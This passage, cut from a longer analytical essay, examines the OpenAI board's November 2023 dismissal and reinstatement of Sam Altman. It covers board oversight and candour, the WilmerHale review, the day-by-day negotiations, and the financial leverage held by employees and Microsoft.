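| *r* = 0.3, plus a channel that catches half of the hidden problems | 65 | 35 | 935 | 35 ÷ 935, about 4% |

If the executive never reports problems, a quarter without reports leaves the directors' estimate of the risk at 10 per cent. If the executive reports 30 per cent of problems, a quarter without reports lowers that estimate only slightly. An independent channel, such as a safety auditor who reports straight to the board, nearly halves the remaining risk, the same effect as persuading the executive to report 65 per cent of problems instead of 30.

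The directors also don't know *r*, and they can learn little about it from silence. Suppose they think it equally likely that their chief executive is candid (*r* = 0.9) or secretive (*r* = 0.3). They would hear nothing in 91 per cent of quarters from a candid chief executive and in 97 per cent from a secretive one. Ten silent quarters in a row, or two and a half years, would raise the probability that he is secretive only from 50 to about 65 per cent.

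A board can learn a lot from discovering a single concealed problem. If a secretive executive hides seven times as many problems as a candid one, one discovery raises the probability that the executive is secretive from 50 to about 88 per cent. This may be why the independent directors gave so much weight to episodes that look minor individually.

That step assumes the report of concealment is true. Suppose the independent channel also produces 20 false reports of concealment in every 1,000 quarters, whoever runs the company. Over that period, the board would receive 35 true reports and 20 false ones with a secretive executive, and 5 true and 20 false with a candid one. One report would then raise the probability that the executive is secretive from 50 to only about 69 per cent. Checking a report is therefore very useful, and in Sutskever's case it might have taken a few conversations. Ten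 reports from one person are also not ten separate pieces of evidence. If Murati had misjudged Altman, many of the memo's items would be wrong for the same reason.

### Ordinary misunderstandings?

A more charitable reading is that OpenAI grew very quickly and that its chief executive was careless about reporting and disliked conflict. TechCrunch describes the executives' complaints as being about a "conflict-averse" management style. A manager who avoids conflict may let each of two colleagues believe he agrees with them, and Sutskever's own examples include a case of this. Asked what the lie was in one episode, he said Altman had told him and another researcher "conflicting things" about how the company would be run. On this reading, the ChatGPT launch was a minor product release that became important only afterwards, and the startup fund was an administrative detail.

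Several of the witnesses also have reasons to see Altman in a bad light. Sutskever and Murati have both founded AI companies, although Sutskever still holds a financial interest in OpenAI and so has a reason not to damage it. Musk's lawyers chose much of the trial evidence to show that Altman had concealed things. Sutskever, however, later signed the letter that called for Altman's return.

The charitable reading explains the ChatGPT episode and much of the quarrelling among executives well, but it explains the safety board episode less well. Altman said the legal team had cleared the model to skip review, and Murati swore that this was untrue. He could have misunderstood a lawyer, but Toner and McCauley describe repeated inaccuracies, and Fortune reports Toner's claim that Altman always had a convenient excuse when the directors raised a concern.

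Honest mistakes should sometimes make matters look worse to the board than they are, but all the errors the directors describe left Altman with more freedom. This suggests that carelessness is not the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because Sutskever was collecting complaints, and nobody has compiled the occasions on which Altman told the board something accurate and unwelcome.

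Wrong information would weaken the directors' control whether or not Altman meant to mislead them, but his intent would affect the remedy. Written rules on what must reach the board and when would address carelessness, since a well-meaning chief executive would follow them. They would do little against deliberate deception, because the chief executive would still be the one filling in the reports. The directors would then need a source of information he did not control, or a different chief executive.

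## The decision to dismiss the chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman, removed him from the board and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay at the company. In their known public statements, the four directors have not named a dangerous model or release that they acted to stop. They said they acted because they could not oversee a chief executive whose word they doubted.

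### The explanations of November 2023

The directors gave their reason in one sentence of the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that day. After a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman was not consistently candid with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They gave no example. They used the word "safety" only to say that Murati's job included running the company's safety work.

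The next day Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, according to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap was not a director. He said the announcement had surprised the executives, and he was relaying what they had gathered from several conversations with the board. He also had to calm worried staff. His memo is good evidence that the directors had not told the executives of any safety emergency, but weaker evidence of what the directors were thinking.

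Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati as interim chief executive on 19 November. He too denied that the board had removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The directors had just hired him, so he had probably heard their reasons directly. But he had been in the job for only a day or so, and he said he would investigate the dismissal, so he evidently did not think he knew all the facts.

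On 22 November, news reports gave a more alarming explanation for the dismissal. Unnamed people at OpenAI said that a research project called Q* had made a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning, and that the board had heard concerns about it shortly before dismissing Altman. The system could reportedly do mathematics at the level of grade-school pupils. This is very weak evidence of the directors' motives, because the sources were anonymous and the directors have not confirmed the report despite many chances to do so. Toner did not mention Q* when she explained the dismissal in 2024, and Sutskever testified under oath that his memo was a complaint about lying and about Altman's treatment of his executives. If the directors had acted to contain a dangerous breakthrough, they would also have had a much better public defence than the one they offered. Confidentiality might explain a few weeks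 of silence about Q*, but it is unlikely to explain silence through several years of interviews and depositions.

### What the directors said later

In the interview that Transformer transcribed, Toner said the directors had been trying to set up "better structures, processes" when two executives began to confide in them, mostly in October 2023. The executives said Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and that there was no point in giving him feedback because he would not change. After several weeks of discussion, all four directors concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Toner called this position "completely unworkable" for a board that was supposed to provide independent oversight.

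She testified similarly at the 2026 trial, saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). McCauley's concerns also included resistance to oversight, lies and the complaints from senior leaders. She added that the nonprofit board's control over the business had come into doubt just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury ruled for OpenAI on 18 May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but it was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

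Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had failed, so they had a motive to improve on their reasons. The oversight argument was already in the announcement of 17 November, so they did not invent it afterwards. But the directors did not connect it to safety in the announcement, and Toner and McCauley made that connection in public only later.

### The WilmerHale review

The board that took over after Altman's return commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI (2023) announced that Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had formed the committee that chose the firm. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of what they had found:

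- **Cause.** A breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal, and the announcement of 17 November had described the board's reasons accurately.
- **Safety.** Worries about whether products were safe or secure did not drive the decision. Nor did worries about how fast development was moving, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told its investors, customers and partners.
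- **Expectations.** The directors believed that they would ease internal management problems, and they did not expect to destabilise the company.
- **Procedure.** They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond.
- **Justification.** They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

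Taylor told reporters that the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

The last finding, that Altman's conduct did not oblige the directors to dismiss him, leaves open whether dismissal was a reasonable choice. The directors could dismiss an officer without cause, so they did not need to show that they had to. The new board went further than the finding and expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

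Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to leave would have reopened the crisis they had come to end. This does not show that they influenced the lawyers, but the board decided what to publish. Taylor described the board's support for Altman as unanimous. Before it elected three more directors that day, the board consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so only three people may have made the decision. D'Angelo's agreement is the most interesting because he had voted to dismiss Altman less than four months earlier and knew the original complaints. He may have found the review convincing, or he may have thought that a second dismissal would fail too.

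OpenAI did not release a report. Toner and McCauley objected in *The Economist* that employees, the press and the public could not read it. *The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation found that many employees and executives had expected a written report. It also reported Altman's recollection that directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the review, which someone involved disputed. OpenAI's summary mentions briefings only for the special committee. If Altman's recollection is wrong, some directors have been supervising him without a full account of why their predecessors stopped trusting him.

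Companies often keep internal investigations private, so the lack of a published report is not in itself suspicious. But without one, outsiders cannot check what the lawyers counted as a "product safety" concern. They may have counted only a belief that some product was dangerous, which would exclude the disputed safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

### A specific danger, or the ability to oversee

The claim that the board acted on a specific danger has almost no support. Lightcap, Shear and OpenAI's summary of the review all contradict it, and the directors have not made that claim. The Q* report is the main evidence for it.

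The claim that the board acted to restore its ability to oversee the company is much better supported. The directors gave this reason on the day, Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath, and the WilmerHale lawyers accepted that loss of trust was the cause. This claim is also compatible with the finding on product safety. An operator who stops trusting the pressure gauge may shut down the plant to replace it, even though the last reading was normal, because she can no longer tell whether the pressure is too high. Toner's complaint about inaccurate reports on safety processes is of this kind.

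A less flattering interpretation is that the directors had an ordinary falling-out with their chief executive. According to OpenAI's summary, they meant to ease "internal management challenges". Much of Sutskever's memo concerned quarrels among executives, and Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role that October. Altman had also tried to remove Toner, although she says the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal by then. A board with no safety mission might have dismissed a chief executive for these reasons.

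The board was probably concerned about both oversight and safety. The dismissal is best described as a decision about oversight, made by directors who wanted it partly for the sake of safety. That made the decision hard to defend to the staff, most of whom still trusted Altman. By the next morning, a senior executive had told them that safety was not the reason for it.

### The alternatives to dismissal

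Once Sutskever sided with the three independent directors, they had the four votes they needed. They could then have used those votes for milder steps:

| Step | Did the board have the means? | Known attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Elect new independent directors | Yes; three seats were empty and four votes were enough | None succeeded in 2023 |
| Hire its own staff or lawyers | Yes, under its general powers over the nonprofit | Lawyers knew of the dismissal in advance; no permanent staff |
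| Require a safety sign-off before each release | Yes in law, but executives had to comply | None known |
| Delay a release | Yes in law, but engineers had to comply | None known |
| Put Altman on leave during an inquiry | Probably, since it could dismiss him without cause | None known |

The main evidence that the directors tried anything short of dismissal is Toner's remark about better structures and processes, along with McCauley's attempt to tighten the conflict-of-interest policy. Neither director has described a proposal for putting the chief executive on leave, delaying a release or making sign-off compulsory.

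Adding new directors before the vote would have made the majority more secure. With four votes out of six, the loss of one supporter would have blocked the dismissal. With three new independent directors who agreed, the majority would have been seven out of nine and would have held even if two of them had changed their minds. But recruiting three qualified people in a few weeks would have been difficult, and Altman and Brockman would have noticed.

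With its own staff or lawyers, the board would have had information that did not pass through Altman. In October 2023, a lawyer could have interviewed the people named in Sutskever's memo whom he had not questioned. The directors could also have set up an anonymous hotline for employees, as the new board did in March 2024. The earlier board's published rules would not have prevented this. A hotline might have brought the executives' complaints to the directors sooner, if the executives had believed it was anonymous.

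A required sign-off would have been the most direct remedy for the safety complaint. The directors could have passed a resolution barring the release of any major model until the internal safety board sent them a dated approval. If Altman had ignored it, they would have had a clear breach to show staff and investors. But a sign-off would not have addressed the complaints of executives who said that Altman set them against one another.

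Delaying a release would have done little to address the directors' complaint about their chief executive. The board could have ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-4 Turbo, which the company had presented to developers on 6 November. But the directors did not claim that the model was dangerous, and a delay would have angered customers without giving the board any new information about the chief executive.

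Placing Altman on leave pending an inquiry would have met two of the reviewers' main criticisms, since the directors would have investigated before deciding and he would have had a chance to answer. It would also have told staff when to expect a decision. Altman might have campaigned against the directors while on leave, but he did that after his dismissal anyway. He later accepted an independent review as part of the settlement that returned him to office, so the inquiry took place while he was chief executive again, under a board that had an interest in keeping him.

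Toner would reply to most of these suggestions that any milder step would have warned Altman. She said the directors were sure that at the first hint he would "do everything in his power to undermine the board". By her account, he had already misled other directors to try to push her out.

The voting rules make that danger look smaller but do not remove it. Altman and Brockman had only two of the four votes they needed to remove anyone, so the other four directors could have survived a fight inside the boardroom if they stayed united. The greater risk was that Altman would put pressure on one of them from outside, through colleagues, investors or friends. Sutskever did change sides within three days of the announcement, so the directors were right to think their majority was fragile. They had less reason to conclude that acting faster would solve the problem.

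### Secrecy and haste

The four directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Murati reportedly learned of the plan the evening before, and Altman learned on a video call minutes before the public did. Microsoft had similarly short notice, according to Foley & Lardner. Brockman, the board's chairman, was not on the call. Evan Epstein, a corporate governance specialist, asked, "Wait a minute, the chairman didn't know?" (quoted in MacLellan, 2023, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*).

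The bylaws help explain this, because the majority could avoid giving notice of a meeting if it first removed Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent. Both men lost their seats on the same day, which is consistent with the majority having done so.

The directors called their review "deliberative", while the WilmerHale lawyers found an "abridged timeframe". Both descriptions can be accurate. The four directors talked intensively for several weeks, but people who have all heard the same complaints do not test those complaints by discussing them with each other.

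Lawyers at Foley & Lardner thought that the board's apparent haste raised doubts about whether the directors had met their duty of care. Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult independent advisers at length, and the lawyers suspected that any consultation had been cursory. Their suspicion was partly wrong, because Toner later said that the board's legal team had known of the plan. Their broader criticism is still sound. They argued that directors should anticipate how employees and investors, as well as the person they dismiss, will respond, and that communications and investor-relations specialists could have helped.

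Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, told MacLellan that a Friday afternoon announcement denied employees the conversations that might have reassured them. She thought the directors might have made the right decision and then undermined it by carrying it out badly.

Secrecy ruled out some preparation. The directors could not have sought Microsoft's support in advance without a serious risk that Altman would hear of it. But they could have done other work in private:

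- **An explanation.** With their lawyers, they could have written a longer statement with two or three checked examples. The shorter one left staff and investors to guess at the reason.
- **A committed successor.** They appointed Murati and predicted "a seamless transition", but she had not wanted Altman to go. They could have identified outside candidates beforehand and approached at least one in confidence.
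- **A plan for employees' money.** Investors were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors could have decided in advance what to tell employees about the sale.
- **A response to resignations.** They could have decided how many departures they were willing to accept, and what they would offer people to stay.

None of this would have guaranteed success. Some explanations might have exposed the executives who had complained, or invited a lawsuit from Altman. Still, the directors do not seem to have foreseen how much they would need an explanation. Their process model predicted Altman's reaction fairly well but other people's poorly. They expected him to fight before the vote and planned carefully to prevent that, but according to the WilmerHale lawyers, they did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company.

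### What kind of error it was

Of the four kinds of unsafe control action, the dismissal best fits the one given at the wrong time or in the wrong order. On 17 November, the directors removed the chief executive before they had checked the evidence, heard his answer, secured a successor or prepared an explanation.

One could instead class the dismissal as the second kind, an action that caused harm, because it destabilised the company and led to most of the directors losing their seats. But whether removing Altman was a mistake depends on whether the complaints against him were true and how serious they were, which the published evidence does not settle. The criticism of the order in which the board acted holds either way, because even directors who were right about Altman needed to be able to show it.

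The board's earlier omissions also belong to the first kind. During 2023 it left three seats empty and had no published rule on what the chief executive must report before a release. With a larger independent majority and a regular record of safety reviews, the directors could have taken their time in November and confronted Altman openly. They had neither, and they believed that if they waited, they would lose the votes they needed to act at all. Reinstating Altman five days later looks like the fourth kind, stopping an action too soon, because no one had yet investigated the complaints.

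## From dismissal to reinstatement, 17–22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, a day before most accounts date the dismissal, the four directors signed the document that ended Altman's employment. The document, an exhibit at the 2026 trial, also named Murati interim chief executive, according to Field, in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. A photograph published with O'Brien (2023) shows Altman that Thursday in a discussion at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in San Francisco.

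A written dismissal required every director's consent, so Altman and Brockman had probably lost their board seats, at least on paper, before they heard anything about it.

### Friday: two calls and four resignations

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix. Within half an hour, Sutskever had told Brockman the news on a second call, and OpenAI published its announcement soon afterwards.

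According to accounts from 2023, Microsoft had very little notice. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he did not know about the dismissal in advance, and that a director should have contacted him because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. Someone else at Microsoft may have heard a few minutes beforehand, but the company had no time to object or prepare.

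On Friday afternoon, Altman was out, Murati was in charge, and the board planned for Brockman to stay on as president. The board could still appoint and dismiss executives, but Brockman wrote on X that evening that he had quit, as Gizmodo reported. Three senior researchers followed him, according to reporting by The Information that SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed: Jakub Pachocki, who was the director of research, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

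Sutskever defended the decision at an all-hands meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover, but he had misjudged how the employees would feel. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that he had not expected them to cheer or "to feel strongly either way".

Altman went back to his house in San Francisco and assembled a team of advisers. It included Chris Lehane, a communications consultant, and Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, according to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." She did not claim to have heard the calls herself. If the reports were accurate, employees were hearing a vivid explanation from Altman's side while the directors had published one sentence.

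### Saturday: talks about a return

By Saturday, Microsoft and several other investors were pressing for Altman's return. The Verge reported that the directors were discussing his return and had agreed in principle to resign, but that a deadline had passed without a deal.

How far the directors had agreed is still unclear. In a text message on Sunday night, Altman complained that the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He also wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept a new configuration of the board. The messages, which Field quotes, are consistent with one director exploring terms that the others had not accepted. They give Altman's side of the story, but he wrote them at the time, to an ally he had little reason to mislead.

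At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives, now openly against the decision, told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, and that she put it even more directly than that. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. The directors who had voted together on Thursday therefore no longer agreed about how much damage the decision justified.

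By 18 November, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house Altman's venture, according to court documents reported by California Insider. The preparations therefore began at least a day before the board chose a new chief executive late on Sunday, 19 November, although in 2023 Microsoft's offer looked like a response to that choice.

### The approach to Anthropic

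The directors also looked for a permanent replacement for Altman. They considered Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and discussed with him a merger of the two companies.

The Information published the first report, Palazzolo's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*. It cited a person with direct knowledge who said that the board had approached Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and that the merger was part of an effort to persuade him to take OpenAI's top job. He quickly turned the job down because of his position at Anthropic. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two sources who said that he declined both the job and the merger.

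Most of the detail comes from Sutskever's testimony. He said the proposal came on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, and that Toner told the other directors about it on a call. The board then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sutskever said they were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not describe, and that the talks were "extremely" brief. He was very unhappy about the proposal, but said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he remembered Toner as the most supportive.

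Who approached whom remains in dispute. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Toner has publicly denied that she brought about the call, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. The 2023 reports rely on unnamed sources, but they appeared within days and agree that OpenAI's side made the approach. That version is more likely, and it could be true even if Toner did not make contact herself.

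The 2023 reports and Sutskever's account also differ on Anthropic's response, with the reports suggesting a quick refusal and Sutskever's account suggesting some enthusiasm. Both can be right if Amodei refused the job and his colleagues spent one call considering the merger.

After Amodei refused, the board approached Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*. Both reportedly declined, so although the board could still offer the post to anyone it chose, it was running out of candidates who would accept.

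### Sunday: the interim chief executive changes sides

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, Lightcap and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, were pushing for a new board. Murati, whom the directors had appointed two days earlier to run the company without Altman, also planned to use that post to rehire him and Brockman. According to the trial exhibits, Altman asked her whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

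That evening, Murati and Altman began an exchange of 78 text messages that lasted 14 hours. In the early hours, Altman asked her whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had explained their reasons to her and would not change their minds. They wanted a new chief executive, whom she identified only as "rando twitch guy", in place that night.

This was Emmett Shear. Field puts the messages at about 2.30 a.m. on Monday, but other accounts date his appointment to Sunday. The accounts agree if the exhibit uses New York time, because it was then 11.30 p.m. on Sunday in San Francisco.

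The directors said in a statement on Sunday that they stood by their decision as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. They said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on something, which Field takes to be this statement.

The 2026 testimony changes the picture of Murati most. In 2023, she appeared to have been surprised by the dismissal and to have stayed loyal to Altman. At the trial, the public learned how much of the case against him had come from her. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the dismissal and seemed uninterested in telling her staff about her own part in the decision. By Toner's account, Murati was watching for a change in the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim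 chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not see that her own support would have done much to legitimise it.

According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors had neither followed a trustworthy process nor been open about the dismissal. Her own text shows that they had privately given her their reasons by Sunday night, so her complaint is fairer if it concerns what they told everyone else.

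Nadella similarly complained that he could not get clear answers from the directors. Yet California Insider reports that directors did cite a pattern of lying and concerns about safety protocols. Nadella evidently heard an explanation but found it unconvincing, since he suspected jealousy or miscommunication instead.

By the end of Sunday, the board had lost the cooperation of Murati, its interim chief executive, and of the other senior managers who were negotiating for Altman's return. The board could still replace her, and Shear accepted the job, but dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing their resignations.

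### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter

On Monday 20 November, the public learned that Altman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft, where Brockman, Pachocki, Sidor and Mądry would join him. Nadella also offered jobs to OpenAI's other employees.

The employees' letter to the board, with Murati as the first signatory, became public the same day. The signatories wrote that the directors had put the company's work at risk by the way they dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors resigned.

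Overnight, Altman had asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She told him it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. This was Murati's paraphrase, written during the dispute, so it shouldn't be taken as the directors' own position. The final version of the letter must date from after Shear's appointment, because the signatories objected to the directors replacing Murati.

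Published counts of the signatures on the letter differ slightly. A widely cited figure is 745 of 770 employees, or about 97 per cent, while Field gives "more than 750". Employees kept signing after the letter appeared, so the two figures probably come from different moments.

Sutskever, an employee and one of the four directors the letter addressed, signed it. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. Scott asked, "For real this time?" She said that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed. Sutskever also apologised in public, and Fortune's *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (2023) quoted him as saying that he "deeply regrets" his part in the events.

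Sutskever's change of side had little effect on the board's legal powers. Four directors remained, so a majority was three, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him. They could even have removed him from the board by written consent. They had lost only the ability to dismiss an officer without a meeting, which needed every director's signature. But if any of the three, such as D'Angelo, had sided with Sutskever, the board would have split two against two.

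The three directors still held their titles, their votes and legal authority over the company's subsidiaries, but in practice they now controlled very little. Nearly all the people Shear was supposed to manage had signed a letter threatening to leave. On Monday afternoon the directors could have ordered a halt to a release, but it is hard to see who would have carried out the order.

### Tuesday night: the settlement

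The parties reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, when it was already Wednesday on the US east coast. This is why some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November. Shear's time as interim chief executive ended after about two days. Everyone who had been on the board a week earlier was affected:

| Person | Position on 15 November | Position under the settlement |
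|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent director | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Independent director | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent director | Left the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Director and chief scientist | Left the board |
| Sam Altman | Director and chief executive | Chief executive again, without a seat |
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and president | Back at the company, without a seat |
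| Bret Taylor | None | Joined the board as chair |
| Larry Summers | None | Joined the board |

Three of the four directors who had approved the dismissal therefore resigned from the board, including Sutskever, although he had signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He remained at OpenAI until about May 2024.

Altman did not get everything he had sought. According to the New Yorker, he had repeatedly insisted that every director who had supported his removal leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Over the weekend, negotiators had discussed requiring the board to absolve Altman of wrongdoing. Instead, he agreed to an internal investigation, and the new directors hired WilmerHale to conduct it. He returned to the board in March 2024, after the review ended.

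Microsoft reportedly sought a board seat but did not get one in the settlement. Investors still had some influence on the choice of directors. That weekend they had drawn up a list of candidates that reportedly included Taylor, a former Salesforce executive. The trial jury also saw text messages in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors. Courthouse News dates these to after Altman's reinstatement, so they may concern the members who joined in 2024 rather than Taylor and Summers.

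Until the end of the crisis, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever had the legal power to keep their seats and refuse to elect anyone, because only directors could elect directors. Altman's return required their consent, which they gave.

The settlement also changed the board's safety expertise. Toner had worked on AI policy for years before she joined, while Taylor and Summers came from business and economics. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she worried the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

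## Why investors and employees could overrule the board

The directors kept their legal powers throughout the crisis. But OpenAI's business depended on labour, computing power and money that other people could withdraw, and most of those people stood to gain if Altman came back.

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* introduces the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a company's future profits. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but engineers and suppliers of computing power can stop the work. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns and given them no vote. It had also paid its staff and Microsoft partly in claims on profit, as young companies with little cash often do. Those who could do the most damage to the company therefore had a strong financial interest in who ran it.

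### The employees' share sale

Employees of a private company cannot sell their stock on an exchange, so they may be unable to turn much of their pay into cash until the company arranges a sale. In November 2023, OpenAI was about to hold a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees and early investors sell shares to new investors. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the offer, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. According to The Information, the offer was in its final stages and could close as early as December.

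The buyers planned to take up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. If OpenAI's 770 employees had sold all of it in equal amounts, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real sums must have varied widely, and former employees and investors could sell too. The previous sale had valued the company at $29 billion, so the same shares were now worth nearly three times as much. Employees had had few earlier chances to sell.

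The dismissal put the sale in doubt, and employees could see within two days that their money depended on Altman's return. By Saturday 18 November, three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price. By that night the offer looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. After the settlement, The Information reported that the sale was on track, and it closed in February 2024.

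Some of these stakes later became much larger. According to The American Bazaar (2026), OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam acknowledged at the 2026 trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million.

### Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft's investments in OpenAI came to more than $13 billion: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the last $10 billion, mostly in credits for Microsoft's cloud services, according to an opinion article in Scientific American, *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. If that is right, Microsoft could have put pressure on the board by withholding the rest, as far as its contracts allowed.

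OpenAI also trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology up to, but not including, AGI. The directors had not declared any system to be AGI, so the licence covered the models OpenAI was selling in 2023. Researchers who moved to Microsoft would therefore probably not have had to start from scratch.

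Microsoft needed OpenAI too. Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and so had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire reported that in a 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had partnered with Microsoft on early personal computers, and Microsoft, then the smaller company, emerged as the stronger one. Cutting OpenAI off would therefore have hurt Microsoft, while hiring its staff would have protected the investment.

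Nadella testified that Microsoft estimated the cost of hiring Altman and his team at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That was almost twice what it had invested in OpenAI. But Microsoft would have to pay this only if the offer failed to make the directors reinstate Altman. Nadella also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

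Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission and "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave together, California Insider reported. Nadella acknowledged messages in which he vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, although Microsoft had no vote on the board.

### Pressure from other investors

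The smaller investors could not outvote the directors either, but they could refuse to give OpenAI more money. The company was on course for more than $1 billion of revenue in 2023 but was not clearly profitable, so it would soon need more funding. Several investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. A write-down takes no cash out of the company, but employees would have learned from it that the investors who had priced their shares now thought them worthless. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors were also pulling out of deals to buy employees' stock.

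Some investors reportedly considered suing. Others, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, were interested in backing a new company if Altman founded one. Customers were looking for alternatives, and more than a hundred reportedly contacted Anthropic.

### Loyalty, fear and silence

Employees had reasons besides money for wanting Altman back. Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that some signatories could lose their work visas by resigning, and took their willingness to run that risk as a sign of loyalty to him. In a November 2026 interview covered by Infobae, Altman instead credited the support to having brought together people motivated by the same mission. Murati's case suggests that someone could support his return out of loyalty to the company without being loyal to him. She had complained about Altman for months, yet she said in 2026 that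 she had acted to protect the mission and the team, and that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her, according to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*.

Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, and she had a reason to discount the employees' letter, since its signatories had demanded that she resign. Robison (2023) described how quickly Toner acquired a bad reputation online, which at least showed employees what could happen to someone who opposed Altman. Exit agreements that came to light in May 2024 allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Those terms applied only to people leaving, so they don't show that anyone threatened employees who declined to sign the letter.

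The directors' silence strengthened all these pressures. An employee who had never seen Sutskever's memo had only one sentence from the board to weigh against years of working for Altman. She might have accepted a financial loss to see him go if the directors had given her reason to believe that he had misled them about safety reviews.

### A bargaining example

The figures in this example are invented. An employee's shares will be worth $2 million if Altman returns and $0.5 million if he does not. An ordinary job elsewhere is worth $0.3 million to her. For simplicity, the example assumes that she gives up her shares if she leaves and that she cares only about money.

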